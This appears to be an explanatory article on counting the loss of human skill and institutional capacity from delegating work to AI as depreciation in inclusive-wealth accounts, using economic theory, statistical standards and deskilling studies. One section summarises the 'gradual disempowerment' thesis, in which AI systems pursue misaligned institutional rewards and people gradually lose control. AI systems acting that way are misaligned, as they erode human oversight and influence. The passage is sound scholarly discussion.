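# Accounting for the loss of human skills and institutional capacity as work is delegated to AI

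## What is inclusive wealth, and why might human skills belong in it?

Inclusive wealth is the total social value of a society's durable assets. These include roads, machines, forests, scientific knowledge, and the population's education, skills and health. Economists developed the measure, which some call comprehensive wealth, because output figures cannot show whether a country is maintaining or using up what later generations will need. For example, a country can raise its output for years by felling its forests, and the figures will not reflect the loss until the timber runs out.

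Human skill may also need to be treated as a durable asset that can wear out, a process accountants call depreciation. AI delegation means handing an artificial intelligence (AI) system a task or decision that a person or organisation used to carry out. It often raises output, but it can also leave people out of practice and less able to check the system's work, and it can reduce what an organisation knows. No statistical office appears to publish accounts that treat this loss of human capacity as depreciation, although economists worked out most of the necessary theory well before current AI systems existed.

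### A case from an accounting firm

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, to which they give the pseudonym AccComp. One of its harder jobs was fixed asset accounting, which means tracking how the value of a client's buildings and equipment falls over time. The books and the tax office follow different rules, and a mismatch between the two can build up for years and then prove very hard to trace. From 2008 AccComp used software that did most of this work. Accountants entered purchase prices and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. The team leader was glad of the time it freed. After seven years the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, and its accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the job by hand. They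 had to relearn it, laboriously, by doing it. (The skill they had lost was, as it happens, the skill of recording depreciation.)

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people. Nobody tested the accountants before and after, and the software was an older kind of automation than today's AI. But randomised trials have found a similar pattern with newer systems. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey, includes a trial with 839 Turkish high-school students. Students with plain access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than a control group but then did worse on an exam without it. The pattern has exceptions. A study cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they first used it.

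While AccComp's software ran, the firm could deliver the same reports in fewer hours and sell the spare hours elsewhere. This would raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP does not fall when an accountant forgets a procedure that she is not using that year. The loss affects GDP only when the firm needs the procedure again and its productivity dips, some years after she forgot it.

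Economists designed GDP for a different purpose. Dasgupta (2011), in *Inclusive National Accounts*, points out that it measures economic activity and was designed for a world in which many people were out of work and resources lay idle. It has served very well for short-run policy. But GDP is a flow, whereas the accountants lost part of a stock. Dasgupta and Mäler (2001), in *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, show that national product can rise for an extended period while wealth declines. Net national product, which subtracts depreciation, can also rise while wealth falls, unless the economy is in a stationary state.

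### Stocks, flows and three human capacities

A stock is an amount that exists at a date, and a flow is an amount per period. Wealth is a stock, income a flow. A capital stock is anything durable that yields benefits over time. Investment adds to it and depreciation reduces it:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + investment − depreciation

Human capital, meaning people's knowledge, skills and health, follows the same arithmetic, but Dasgupta observes that transferring it from one person to another takes resources. Skills also depreciate mostly through disuse, whereas machines wear out mostly through use. Delegating work to AI can therefore both increase depreciation and reduce investment. An experienced worker who stops practising loses a skill she once had, which is depreciation and is called deskilling. A newcomer who never does the work that would have taught him the skill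 doesn't acquire it, which is missing investment and is called never-skilling. The loss from never-skilling may not show until the experienced workers retire.

Expertise, the first of three capacities at issue, is a person's own command of the work. The natural test of it is unaided skill, meaning how well the person performs a task without AI help. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston says of people who perform well with AI that "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". Just as a loan lets people spend more today without making them richer, AI can improve their performance without adding to their expertise.

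Oversight ability is people's ability to notice, diagnose and correct errors in an AI system's work, and to take over from it. One AccComp accountant described checking the software's results at "an approximate level only, and mainly just trusting that they will be correct". Institutional capacity is what an organisation can do because of its shared knowledge, routines, records and trained successors, beyond the skills of any one member. AccComp lost some of this capacity too, since for a time the firm as a whole could not carry out the process without the software.

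Each of these lasts and yields benefits over time, so each looks like capital. Oversight ability differs from the others because most of its benefit comes on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, so it is easy to undervalue in years when nothing does.

### The theory

To add a stock of skill to a stock of software, one needs a common unit. Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, derive one from the well-being of present and future people. Let C(s) stand for everything people consume at time s, including leisure, health services and what nature provides free, and let U(C(s)) be the well-being this yields at that moment. Intergenerational well-being at date t is the discounted sum of all such well-being from t onwards:

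V(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ U(C(s)) · e^(−δ(s−t)) ds, with δ ≥ 0

The evaluator discounts future well-being at the rate δ. If δ = 0, a future generation counts as much as the present one. Economic development is sustained at time t if V is not falling (dV/dt ≥ 0).

Future consumption depends on the capital stocks people hold now, K(t), and on what their society will do with them. Given a forecast of what society will do, V is a function of the stocks and the date: V(t) = V(K(t), t). The separate t stands for influences that change for reasons outside the model, such as technical progress from abroad.

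The shadow price of asset i is the change in V that one more unit of it would bring:

pᵢ(t) = ∂V/∂Kᵢ(t)

For fixed asset accounting, it is the amount by which the well-being of everyone, now and later, would rise if society had slightly more of that skill. Arrow and colleagues also treat the passing of time as an asset, with the price r(t) = ∂V/∂t, so that the outside influences have a place in the total. Wealth is then the sum of all assets, each weighted by its shadow price:

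W(t) = r(t)·t + Σ pᵢ(t)·Kᵢ(t)

Their central proposition is that a small change to an economy raises intergenerational well-being if and only if it raises wealth at constant shadow prices. The proof takes two lines. For a small change, calculus gives

ΔV = (∂V/∂t)·Δt + Σ (∂V/∂Kᵢ)·ΔKᵢ

and replacing the derivatives by the names just given to them turns this into

ΔV = r·Δt + Σ pᵢ·ΔKᵢ

The right-hand side is the change in wealth with prices held fixed. The two sides are equal, so they have the same sign.

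Genuine saving is the net change in all capital stocks over a period, valued at constant shadow prices. Arrow and colleagues prefer the term "comprehensive investment" and include the time term in it. In Dasgupta's example, a country invests 5 billion dollars in machines, people and research during a year and depletes nature by 6 billion at shadow prices. Its genuine saving is minus 1 billion, so its development that year was unsustainable, regardless of what happened to GDP. When population is growing, the test applies to wealth per head, and only under fairly strong assumptions.

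The proof is short because the proposition is an equivalence that follows from the definition of shadow prices. As Dasgupta acknowledges, it has no empirical content. All the difficulty lies in finding out what the shadow prices are. Three features of these prices matter for human skill.

The prices used to measure inclusive wealth depend on a forecast. In Dasgupta's example, a writing desk that will stand unused is worthless today, and two evaluators who agree about everything except the desk's future will price it differently. The forecast must also include counterfactuals, because an asset's price depends on how things would have gone with slightly more or less of it.

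The forecast can be of a badly run economy. Dasgupta and Mäler's results hold even where waste and injustice are widespread, because they do not assume, as older welfare economics often did, that the government optimises on its citizens' behalf. The shadow price of a skill is therefore its value in the society that will actually exist, where firms may cut training too far because a competitor did. This can differ widely from the skill's market price. Dasgupta writes the shadow price as the market price plus the value of effects on third parties. For example, a hospital pays a doctor for treating patients, but it may pay her nothing extra when her published corrections of a faulty AI system protect colleagues elsewhere.

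The last is that prices stay fixed while quantities change. If AI makes unaided diagnosticians rare and each remaining one more valuable, the total value of the skill could rise while the amount of it falls. Over longer periods, Arrow and colleagues deduct such capital gains before comparing wealth at two dates. In accounting terms, they separate the volume change (the change in how much of an asset exists) from the revaluation (the change in what a unit is worth).

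Adding AI and human skill into one sum does not assume that one can replace the other, because the prices used to value them reflect how far AI can substitute for people. If a skill is close to some dangerous minimum, its price could be so high that no amount of software would make up for losing more of it.

### An example with two assets

Suppose, for illustration, that an economy holds 1,000 units of AI capital and 1,000 units of human skill. Over a year it adds a net 30 units of AI capital, each with a shadow price of 1, and loses 20 units of skill because people have stopped practising. Genuine saving is therefore 30 − 20p, where p is the shadow price of a unit of skill. It is positive if p is below 1.5 and negative if p is above 1.5.

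We might derive p from the future benefits of a unit of skill. Suppose that a unit yields 0.05 a year in ordinary work, and a further 2 in any year when the AI fails badly and people must take over. Suppose also that discounting and forgetting together reduce the present value of future benefits by 10% for each year of delay. If q is the yearly chance of a bad AI failure, then p = (0.05 + 2q) / 0.10.

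| Forecast chance of failure per year | Shadow price of skill | Change in AI capital | Change in skill, at its shadow price | Genuine saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1.0 | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| 3 in 40 | 2.0 | +30 | −40 | −10 |

Two evaluators could agree on every quantity in this economy and still disagree on whether it is getting richer, because one expects a serious failure every forty years and the other about every thirteen. In a year without a failure, output can rise in all three rows. The example goes slightly beyond the theory as Dasgupta presents it, since he sets chance aside as a technical matter. The value of oversight ability depends mostly on the chance of a failure, so V has to become an expected value.

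The accounting for AI capital is no more settled. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that AI models lose value at four to eighteen times the rates accountants now apply to software, research and the hardware the models run on. Models lose value because better or cheaper rivals appear, not because they wear out. At constant shadow prices, a model that still does what it did last year is the same quantity of capital, and only its withdrawal from use reduces the stock. An accountant who deducted the full fall in market value could find AI capital shrinking in the example, and genuine saving would then be negative at any positive price of skill. Forgetting is a clearer case of lost capital because it reduces the quantity of skill.

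Published estimates of inclusive wealth include human capital, but they measure it in a way that would miss AccComp's loss. In their study of five countries between 1995 and 2000, Arrow and colleagues took human capital per worker as proportional to e^(0.085·T), where T is the average number of years of education. They multiplied this by the number of workers and adjusted for mortality. Four more years of education raise the measured stock per worker by about 40%, but seven years of relying on software leave it unchanged because they don't alter anyone's schooling. Arrow and colleagues calculated the price of human capital by dividing the total wage bill by the stock. If deskilled workers earned less, the loss would therefore lower the price but not the stock, and a calculation at constant prices would omit it.

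That omission could be serious, because adding another neglected asset changed the same economists' result for Venezuela. The country failed their test of sustained wealth per head until they counted improvements in health. Leaving out a loss of skills would presumably have the opposite effect, making a country's wealth look better sustained than it is.

### Why institutions are hard to enter as a stock

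Institutional capacity fits this scheme less well than expertise does. Dasgupta includes institutions in a society's productive base, but he treats some of them (the rule of law, social norms and habitual practices) as "enabling" assets, which work by changing the value of other assets. Where the courts are corrupt, owners cannot protect their property, so it is worth less even if it is physically unchanged. Something similar can happen inside a firm. If a bank keeps all its experienced loan officers but abolishes the meeting at which they could overrule the scoring model, their skill is worth less even though they still have it.

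In the wealth formula, such a change lowers the p's but does not change any K. Genuine saving holds the p's constant and counts only changes in the K's, so the loss would not be counted. Dasgupta and Mäler had earlier concluded that it is not useful to regard institutions as simply another form of capital, because institutions guide the allocation of resources, including capital. They model institutions as a "resource allocation mechanism", a rule that maps the stocks a society holds today to the whole future path of its consumption and stocks.

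Arrow and colleagues put institutional change into the time term, r(t). They write that a reliable theory of political economy would make it possible to trace future institutions back to today's stocks and institutions. They know of no such theory, so they treat unexplained institutional change as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model. In their estimates, they approximate r(t) by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that measured inputs do not explain. They interpret the level of total factor productivity as an index of knowledge and institutions combined.

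The residual is an awkward place to put institutional capacity when work is delegated to AI. A firm that adopts AI may become more efficient while it loses the routines and successors that would let it work without AI. Both effects enter the residual with opposite signs, so neither can be identified from it. The change is also not exogenous in the ordinary sense, since the AI capital caused it. The theory can account for this if the forecast includes a link from more AI to weaker institutions. The damage then lowers the shadow price of AI capital below its market price. Arrow and colleagues note that in imperfect economies a shadow price can even be negative while the market price is positive. But such a forecast requires a theory of institutions, which they say is missing. Parts of institutional capacity, such as the number of trained successors for a post, look easier to count directly.

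### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The most far-reaching account of how AI could affect institutions is the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose influence over society step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) bases this thesis on six claims. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They serve these preferences partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they rely on human labour and thought. If they rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one system can worsen problems in the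 others. If the systems together drift far enough from human preferences, people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

The thesis depends on the second claim, that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and give them some say. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But even those states needed people to staff their ministries and police, so they are only partial evidence of what would happen if a state did not need its people at all. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a case has never been observed.

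If the claim is right, human participation has a benefit that no employer pays for. In Dasgupta's sum, this benefit belongs among the effects on third parties, and it would raise the shadow price of working skill above the wage. But the benefit comes from people being needed. If AI did the same work for less money, a population might keep all its skills and still lose its leverage, and an account of skill would not record the loss. There is a firmer link in the other direction, from a falling need for people to a loss of skill. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals have less reason to train for a task once it looks likely to be automated, so human capital can start to fall before AI has taken over any of the work. They also expect GDP growth to look strong throughout.

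*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is sympathetic to the thesis but "very uncertain" how likely such scenarios are. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI might itself help people through the problem, and that a loss of influence might stop well short of catastrophe. Whether people would see such a loss coming depends partly on measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they concede that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point for judging these measurements.

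## What do today's accounts record about human skill?

Countries compile GDP and their national balance sheets according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard first published more than seventy years ago. The sixth version, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), devotes more space than earlier versions to well-being and its sustainability. A final edition will replace the current pre-edited text.

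The United Nations' *Measuring the sustainability of well-being*, a draft chapter of the new manual, divides the stocks on which future well-being depends into economic, natural, human and social capital. Economic capital consists of buildings, machines, software, contracts and financial assets, all of which belong on the national balance sheet. Natural capital is only partly included. A country records the minerals and timber that somebody owns, but not the protection that a coastal ecosystem gives to the houses behind it. Human and social capital are not on the balance sheet.

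The accounts include some flows related to human capital, such as pay and spending on education, training and health care. In the case of AccComp, the accounting firm whose staff forgot how to do fixed asset accounting, they would have covered the software, the salaries and any course fees, but they had no entry for what the accountants could do. The United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, another draft chapter, states that the SNA focuses on the outputs of economic activity rather than its outcomes. National accountants measure the teaching that a school supplies, but what the pupils still know ten years later is outside their remit.

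### Why human capital is off the balance sheet

One argument for leaving human capital off the balance sheet depends on what counts as production. Teaching counts because one person can supply it to another, but learning does not because nobody can do it for the student. If learning creates human capital, then human capital is not a produced asset, and spending on a degree is not investment in the way spending on a bridge is. The United Nations treats the question as unsettled and suggests revisiting it in light of recent work on knowledge products and marketing assets.

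Even if the argument is right, it seems to affect how to classify human capital more than whether to include it. North Sea oil is on the balance sheet although nobody produced it, and the 2025 SNA deducts its depletion as a cost to whoever extracts it. An account could similarly record the loss of skill without calling the original education an investment.

The other argument is about ownership. An economic asset needs an owner who benefits from it, and accountants often infer ownership from who paid. A firm that pays to train its staff would then own their human capital, which is uncomfortably close to saying that it owns them. It is more natural to say that people own their skills and use them to earn a living, but this makes deskilling awkward to record. AccComp chose the software and gained the spare hours, while the skill that decayed belonged to its accountants, so it isn't obvious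 whether the depreciation should reduce the firm's income or theirs. A rule modelled on depletion would charge the firm, since its activity used up the asset, but the SNA has no such rule for skill.

Including human capital would also change many headline figures. Spending on schools, which now counts as consumption, would become investment. Wages would become a payment for the services of capital that workers own, and governments and employers would appear to give an asset to everyone whose education they paid for. The United Nations notes that statisticians have worked out accounting solutions to these problems, but it wants a wider discussion before anyone adopts them. It does not consider the difficulty of measurement the main obstacle, since many assets already on the balance sheet are also hard to measure. For now, countries may compile human capital in supplementary tables.

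### Social capital

The draft chapter defines social capital as the formal and informal institutions and networks that help societies and economies function. Statisticians track it almost entirely through physical rather than monetary indicators. The Conference of European Statisticians recommends five: generalised trust, social ties that bridge different groups, voter turnout, the percentage of women in parliament, and contributions to international institutions. Methods for valuing social capital in money are undeveloped, and the United Nations questions whether a monetary value is needed.

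None of the five would change if a hospital lost the last people who could run a ward without its AI system. This kind of institutional capacity is partly human capital and partly social capital, and neither heading captures it well. The chapter briefly notes that colleagues who share what they know produce benefits beyond their individual skills, so adding up individuals understates what they can do together. The balance sheet may record some of this as goodwill, but only when one firm buys another. The preference for physical indicators is not necessarily a weakness, though, because a count of the people who can take over a post would be more useful than a poor estimate of their value in dollars.

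### Three ways to measure human capital

The economists Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed the lifetime-income method in papers published in 1989 and 1992. It treats a person as an asset whose value is the present value of her future earnings. For someone of a given sex and level of education at age a, the value is

h(a) = w(a) + s(a) · [(1 + g) / (1 + r)] · h(a + 1)

Here w(a) is average annual earnings at that age, allowing for the chance of being out of work; s(a) is the chance of surviving another year; g is expected wage growth; and r is the discount rate. The value is zero after retirement, so the calculation starts with the last year of work and runs backwards. (The full version has an extra term for people still in education, who may earn more later.)

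The best-known application is the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), which has wealth estimates for 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. It sets g at zero and r at 4%, and assumes that people retire at 65. Suppose that a woman of 62 earns $40,000 a year and has a 99% chance of surviving each year. In thousands of dollars:

h(64) = 40

h(63) = 40 + (0.99 / 1.04) × 40 ≈ 78.1

h(62) = 40 + (0.99 / 1.04) × 78.1 ≈ 114.3

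When she turns 63, her human capital falls by about $36,200 because she has one year fewer to work. This method counts that loss as depreciation, along with losses from deaths. Whether she has kept in practice makes no difference unless it affects earnings. Even then, the effect would probably not count as depreciation, because a change in what the labour market pays for a given education is a revaluation.

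The method is even less suited to never-skilling. The World Bank estimates what a woman of 30 will earn at 50 from the wages of women who are 50 now and have the same education. If an AI system does all the drafting from which a young lawyer would have learned her trade, the calculation still assigns her the future earnings of lawyers who learned it before such systems existed. If she turns out to be worth less to employers, the estimate will reflect this only as people like her reach older ages.

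The cost-based method adds up what people, firms and governments have spent on creating human capital, then deducts depreciation. The spending includes schooling, employers' courses, books and, if the statistician can value it, time spent studying at home. The World Bank objects that such a measure reflects only the cost of production and ignores demand. The method also has a problem with deskilling, because the statistician has to assume the rate of depreciation in advance. Suppose AccComp had spent $10,000 training an accountant in fixed assets, and the statistician wrote this off evenly over twenty years. After seven years with the software, the account would still show $6,500, although she had forgotten the procedure. If the firm then bought her a $4,000 refresher course, the account would show $10,500, more than when she was first trained, although she would have recovered only some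 of what she had lost.

A better depreciation rate would help, but the draft SNA chapter gives several reasons why one is hard to find. Human capital consists of skills with different useful lives. People build it up over decades, and new technology can make part of it obsolete. A single rate for "education" would cover both the arithmetic an accountant uses daily and the tax rules she now leaves to software.

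The remaining approach uses indicators, such as years of schooling or test scores. The World Bank's Human Capital Index combines child survival, stunting, adult survival, expected years of school and international test scores to estimate how productive a child born today will be as a worker. A score of 0.5 means the child will be half as productive as she would be with complete education and full health. The index has no depreciation entry because it measures the conditions in which children grow up rather than a stock that adults hold. In principle, indicators are the best of the three approaches for measuring deskilling, because repeated tests of the same adults would show a loss directly, without assumptions about wages or service lives.

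In 2026 the World Bank extended its Human Capital Index to cover learning at work, and called the new version the Human Capital Index Plus. The addition is relevant because much never-skilling would occur at work. But any such index has to infer learning from something statisticians can observe in many countries. If they use time spent in a job, they will count a trainee who watches an AI system do the instructive part of the work as learning as much as one who does that part herself.

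### Can the World Bank's index register a loss of skill?

The World Bank estimates that human capital made up about 60% of the world's wealth in 2020, so the way it is measured largely determines what happens to the total. The Bank calculates human capital twice, first in nominal terms. For the nominal figure, it uses over 1,500 household and labour force surveys to estimate how earnings vary with schooling, sex and age. It then scales the results up to match total labour income in the national accounts, applies the lifetime-income method and multiplies by the number of people in each group.

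The second figure is meant to show whether the stock is growing once general price changes are out of the way. It uses a Törnqvist volume index, which adds up the growth rates of different assets, each weighted by its average share of nominal wealth in the two years:

ln(Qₜ / Qₜ₋₁) = Σ ½ (vᵢ,ₜ + vᵢ,ₜ₋₁) · ln(qᵢ,ₜ / qᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Q is the volume of total wealth, qᵢ is the quantity of asset i (hectares of farmland, barrels of oil) and vᵢ is its share of nominal wealth. Multiplying the yearly changes together gives a chained series. This method can combine hectares with barrels without treating them as equivalent.

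The volume of human capital is the number of men and women in the labour force, multiplied by a schooling index from the Penn World Table, an economic dataset. The index assumes that a year of education adds the same amount everywhere, whatever its quality. The volume therefore changes only with the size of the labour force and its years of schooling. If everyone of a given age and education became worse at their job, the volume would not change.

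The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024) catalogues the data behind the estimates. The inputs for human capital are population, survival, employment, enrolment, educational attainment and earnings, and they include no test of what any worker can do.

The World Bank acknowledges the general problem, giving the example that its index records farmland lost to desert but not nutrients lost from the remaining soil. The index would likewise miss the loss of skill among AccComp's accountants, because their number and their diplomas stayed the same. The Bank writes that real wealth should rise when existing workers upgrade their skills, but in the current index, the only skill upgrade that adds to the quantity of human capital is more schooling.

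Finer data would fix part of this. In an experiment for Indonesia and the United States, the Bank split the labour force into eight groups, by sex and four levels of education, and weighted each by its earnings. This raised measured growth in human capital for the United States, where the share of highly educated workers is larger and rising, and lowered it for Indonesia. The statistical offices of Canada and the United Kingdom use the same approach in experimental estimates. It measures differences between groups better, but still doesn't detect a loss of skill within a group. The Bank would also like to divide workers by experience, which could make deskilling even harder to detect, since AccComp's accountants gained seven years of experience during the period in which they forgot the procedure.

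### Two cases with wages and skill

Two invented cases illustrate the difference between skill and its price. Both begin with a group of workers of the same age and education whose human capital is worth 100. In the first case, the workers start to use AI, their unaided skill falls by 10% and their wages rise by 5%. In the second, AI makes their work cheaper to replace, so their wages fall by 20%, but their skill does not change. Both cases assume that the wage changes are permanent and leave aside inflation, ageing and new training.

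| Measure | Skill −10%, wages +5% | Skill unchanged, wages −20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime income, nominal value | 105 | 80 |
| Volume change, if quantity means workers and schooling | 0 | 0 |
| Revaluation on the same basis | +5 | −20 |
| Cost of past education and training | 100 | 100 |
| Years of schooling | No change | No change |
| World Bank's volume of human capital | No change | No change |
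| Test of unaided skill | −10% | No change |
| Volume change, if quantity means tested skill | −10 | 0 |
| Revaluation on the same basis | +15 | −20 |

Only the first group lost any skill, yet the nominal value shows a gain in human capital for that group and a loss of a fifth for the second. The World Bank's volume measure avoids reporting a false loss for the second group, but it misses the loss of skill in the first. Its editions before 2024 removed inflation with a general price index for GDP, so they would have wrongly reported the changes of +5% and −20% as real.

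The last two rows are closest to what the theory of inclusive wealth requires. In the first case, the quantity of skill falls from 100 to 90 and its value rises to 105, so the price per unit appears to have risen by about 17%. But the wage now pays for a person working with an AI system rather than for unaided skill, so some of the extra 15 is a return on the software, paid to the worker. Separating that return from the price of skill would require knowing what the same person could earn without AI, which few employers would now have reason to find out.

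The second case may also be harmful, because a fall in price this year can lead to the disinvestment in training that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Recording that loss now would still be a mistake, because no one has yet forgotten or failed to learn anything.

Wages affect the World Bank's index of total wealth only through its weights, and a fall in wages can perversely make measured real wealth grow slightly faster. Suppose human capital is 60% of a country's wealth and its volume grows by 1% in a year, while the volume of everything else grows by 4%. With steady prices, the index rises by about 2.20%. If wages fall by 20% during the year, human capital has a smaller share of nominal wealth, so its slow growth counts for less and the index rises by about 2.28%.

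### Market prices and social value

Both the SNA and the World Bank value assets at exchange value, the price at which an asset is or would be traded. Unlike a shadow price, exchange value leaves out effects on third parties. There are good reasons to use it, because it is consistent with GDP, which lets an accountant compare a loss of wealth with the income earned in the same year, and it rests largely on actual transactions. The Bank acknowledges that using exchange values makes its estimates of human capital too low, because they omit the wider benefits of an educated population. The estimates also omit unpaid work such as childcare.

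For oversight ability, the gap between exchange value and shadow price could be large. Suppose that in the earlier two-asset example employers pay for ordinary work but not for the ability to take over when AI fails. The exchange value of a unit of skill is then 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, and the accounts would show a gain of 30 − (20 × 0.5) = 20. At shadow prices, with one serious failure expected every twenty years, genuine saving was zero. An accountant could therefore count the lost skill correctly and still be wrong about whether the country was maintaining its wealth, because the price was wrong.

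Exchange values still require a forecast. The Bank holds future earnings at their current level, which it calls "the least subjective and most transparent assumption". That is reasonable for comparing 151 countries, but it is also a prediction that AI will not change what any kind of worker earns. The Bank describes its figures as a conservative baseline and suggests using models to explore the effects of changes in policies or markets. Estimating a shadow price for oversight would require such a model, and the model would have to include the chance of an AI failure.

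### The AI side of the account

An account of skill loss also has to include the AI that might make up for it, and those figures are unreliable too. Software counts as economic capital, so a firm that builds an AI system to use for several years is investing, and it records the system as an asset on its balance sheet. A firm that pays a monthly fee for the same system is buying a service, so its accounts show an operating cost and no asset. If the supplier is abroad, the fee is an import and the AI capital belongs to another country. A country could lose a good deal of unaided skill by relying on a rented system while its wealth accounts show neither the loss nor any asset in exchange.

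The World Bank's volume figures for machines, buildings and software come from the Penn World Table and include an adjustment for quality, whereas its figures for people adjust only for schooling. Where AI is recorded in the accounts, a better model therefore counts as more capital, to the extent that the adjustment works for AI, while an accountant who can no longer do the job without it counts the same as before.

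## How much skill do people lose, or never gain, when they rely on AI?

An account that treats lost skill as depreciation needs a rate of loss, which neither the national accounts nor the World Bank's wealth estimates provide. Evidence for that rate has to come from studies that test how well people perform without AI. Researchers can detect deskilling, which counts as depreciation, by testing the same people before and after they begin to rely on AI. Never-skilling counts as missing investment, and because these people never had the skill, researchers have to compare newcomers who use AI with similar people who learned without it.

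*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another risk, mis-skilling, in which a person learns something false by accepting faulty AI output. An ordinary test can miss this if it doesn't include cases the AI got wrong.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She is looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and a higher rate lowers her patients' risk of later cancer.

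Budzyń and colleagues, in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to flag adenomas during colonoscopies. All had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, Lenharo reports, and they had the system only on some days. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

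*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the starting level. A drop remained after statistical adjustment. But nobody randomised the doctors or the days, so a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain some of it. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

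A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. (Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.) The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure stands in for the adenoma detection rate, which requires laboratory analysis.

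| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided detection differed significantly between the first phase and the last, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed no deskilling.

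The Norwegian data don't rule out a loss of skill, though. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two intervals overlap. At the bottom of the Norwegian interval, detection would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

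The trials also differ in when they tested people. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is gone. If so, it may not have been a loss of skill. The Polish team's explanation is that exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor who looks less carefully because she is used to having AI as a second check still has her skill but uses less of it, much as a factory can run its machines for fewer hours without scrapping any. Only a loss of skill counts as depreciation, although a missed adenoma harms the patient in either case.

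Another three-year study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady and that doctors who were already good at it kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues note that the effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of three more years of practice.

### School mathematics

The main evidence on never-skilling comes from the randomised trial in a Turkish high school mentioned earlier. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of practice session. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports the trial and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

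The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution and common student mistakes, and directed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

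| Practice with | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | +0.14 (48% higher) | −0.05 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | +0.36 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

The 17% is an imprecise estimate, since its standard error implies a range from about 3% to 30%. The students learned less mathematics in an hour and a half than their classmates did, but they did not get worse at it during the session. An accountant should therefore enter the shortfall as lower investment, not as a loss of existing skill like the Polish figure.

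When Bastani and colleagues asked plain GPT-4 for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. There was no clear sign of mis-skilling, in which students learn the AI's mistakes. On the exam, students who had practiced with plain GPT-4 did not do clearly worse on the problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers think these students learned less mainly because they used it as a "crutch". Their most common message was "What is the answer?" The students themselves did not think they had learned less.

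The guided tutor shows that a tool's design can change the result. The researchers assigned it at random, so the students' own choices can't explain the difference. But the tutor differed from plain GPT-4 both in having the correct answers and in withholding answers from students, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The tutor's users also did no better than the control group on the exam, even though they had scored more than twice as well in practice.

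### Programmers learning a new library

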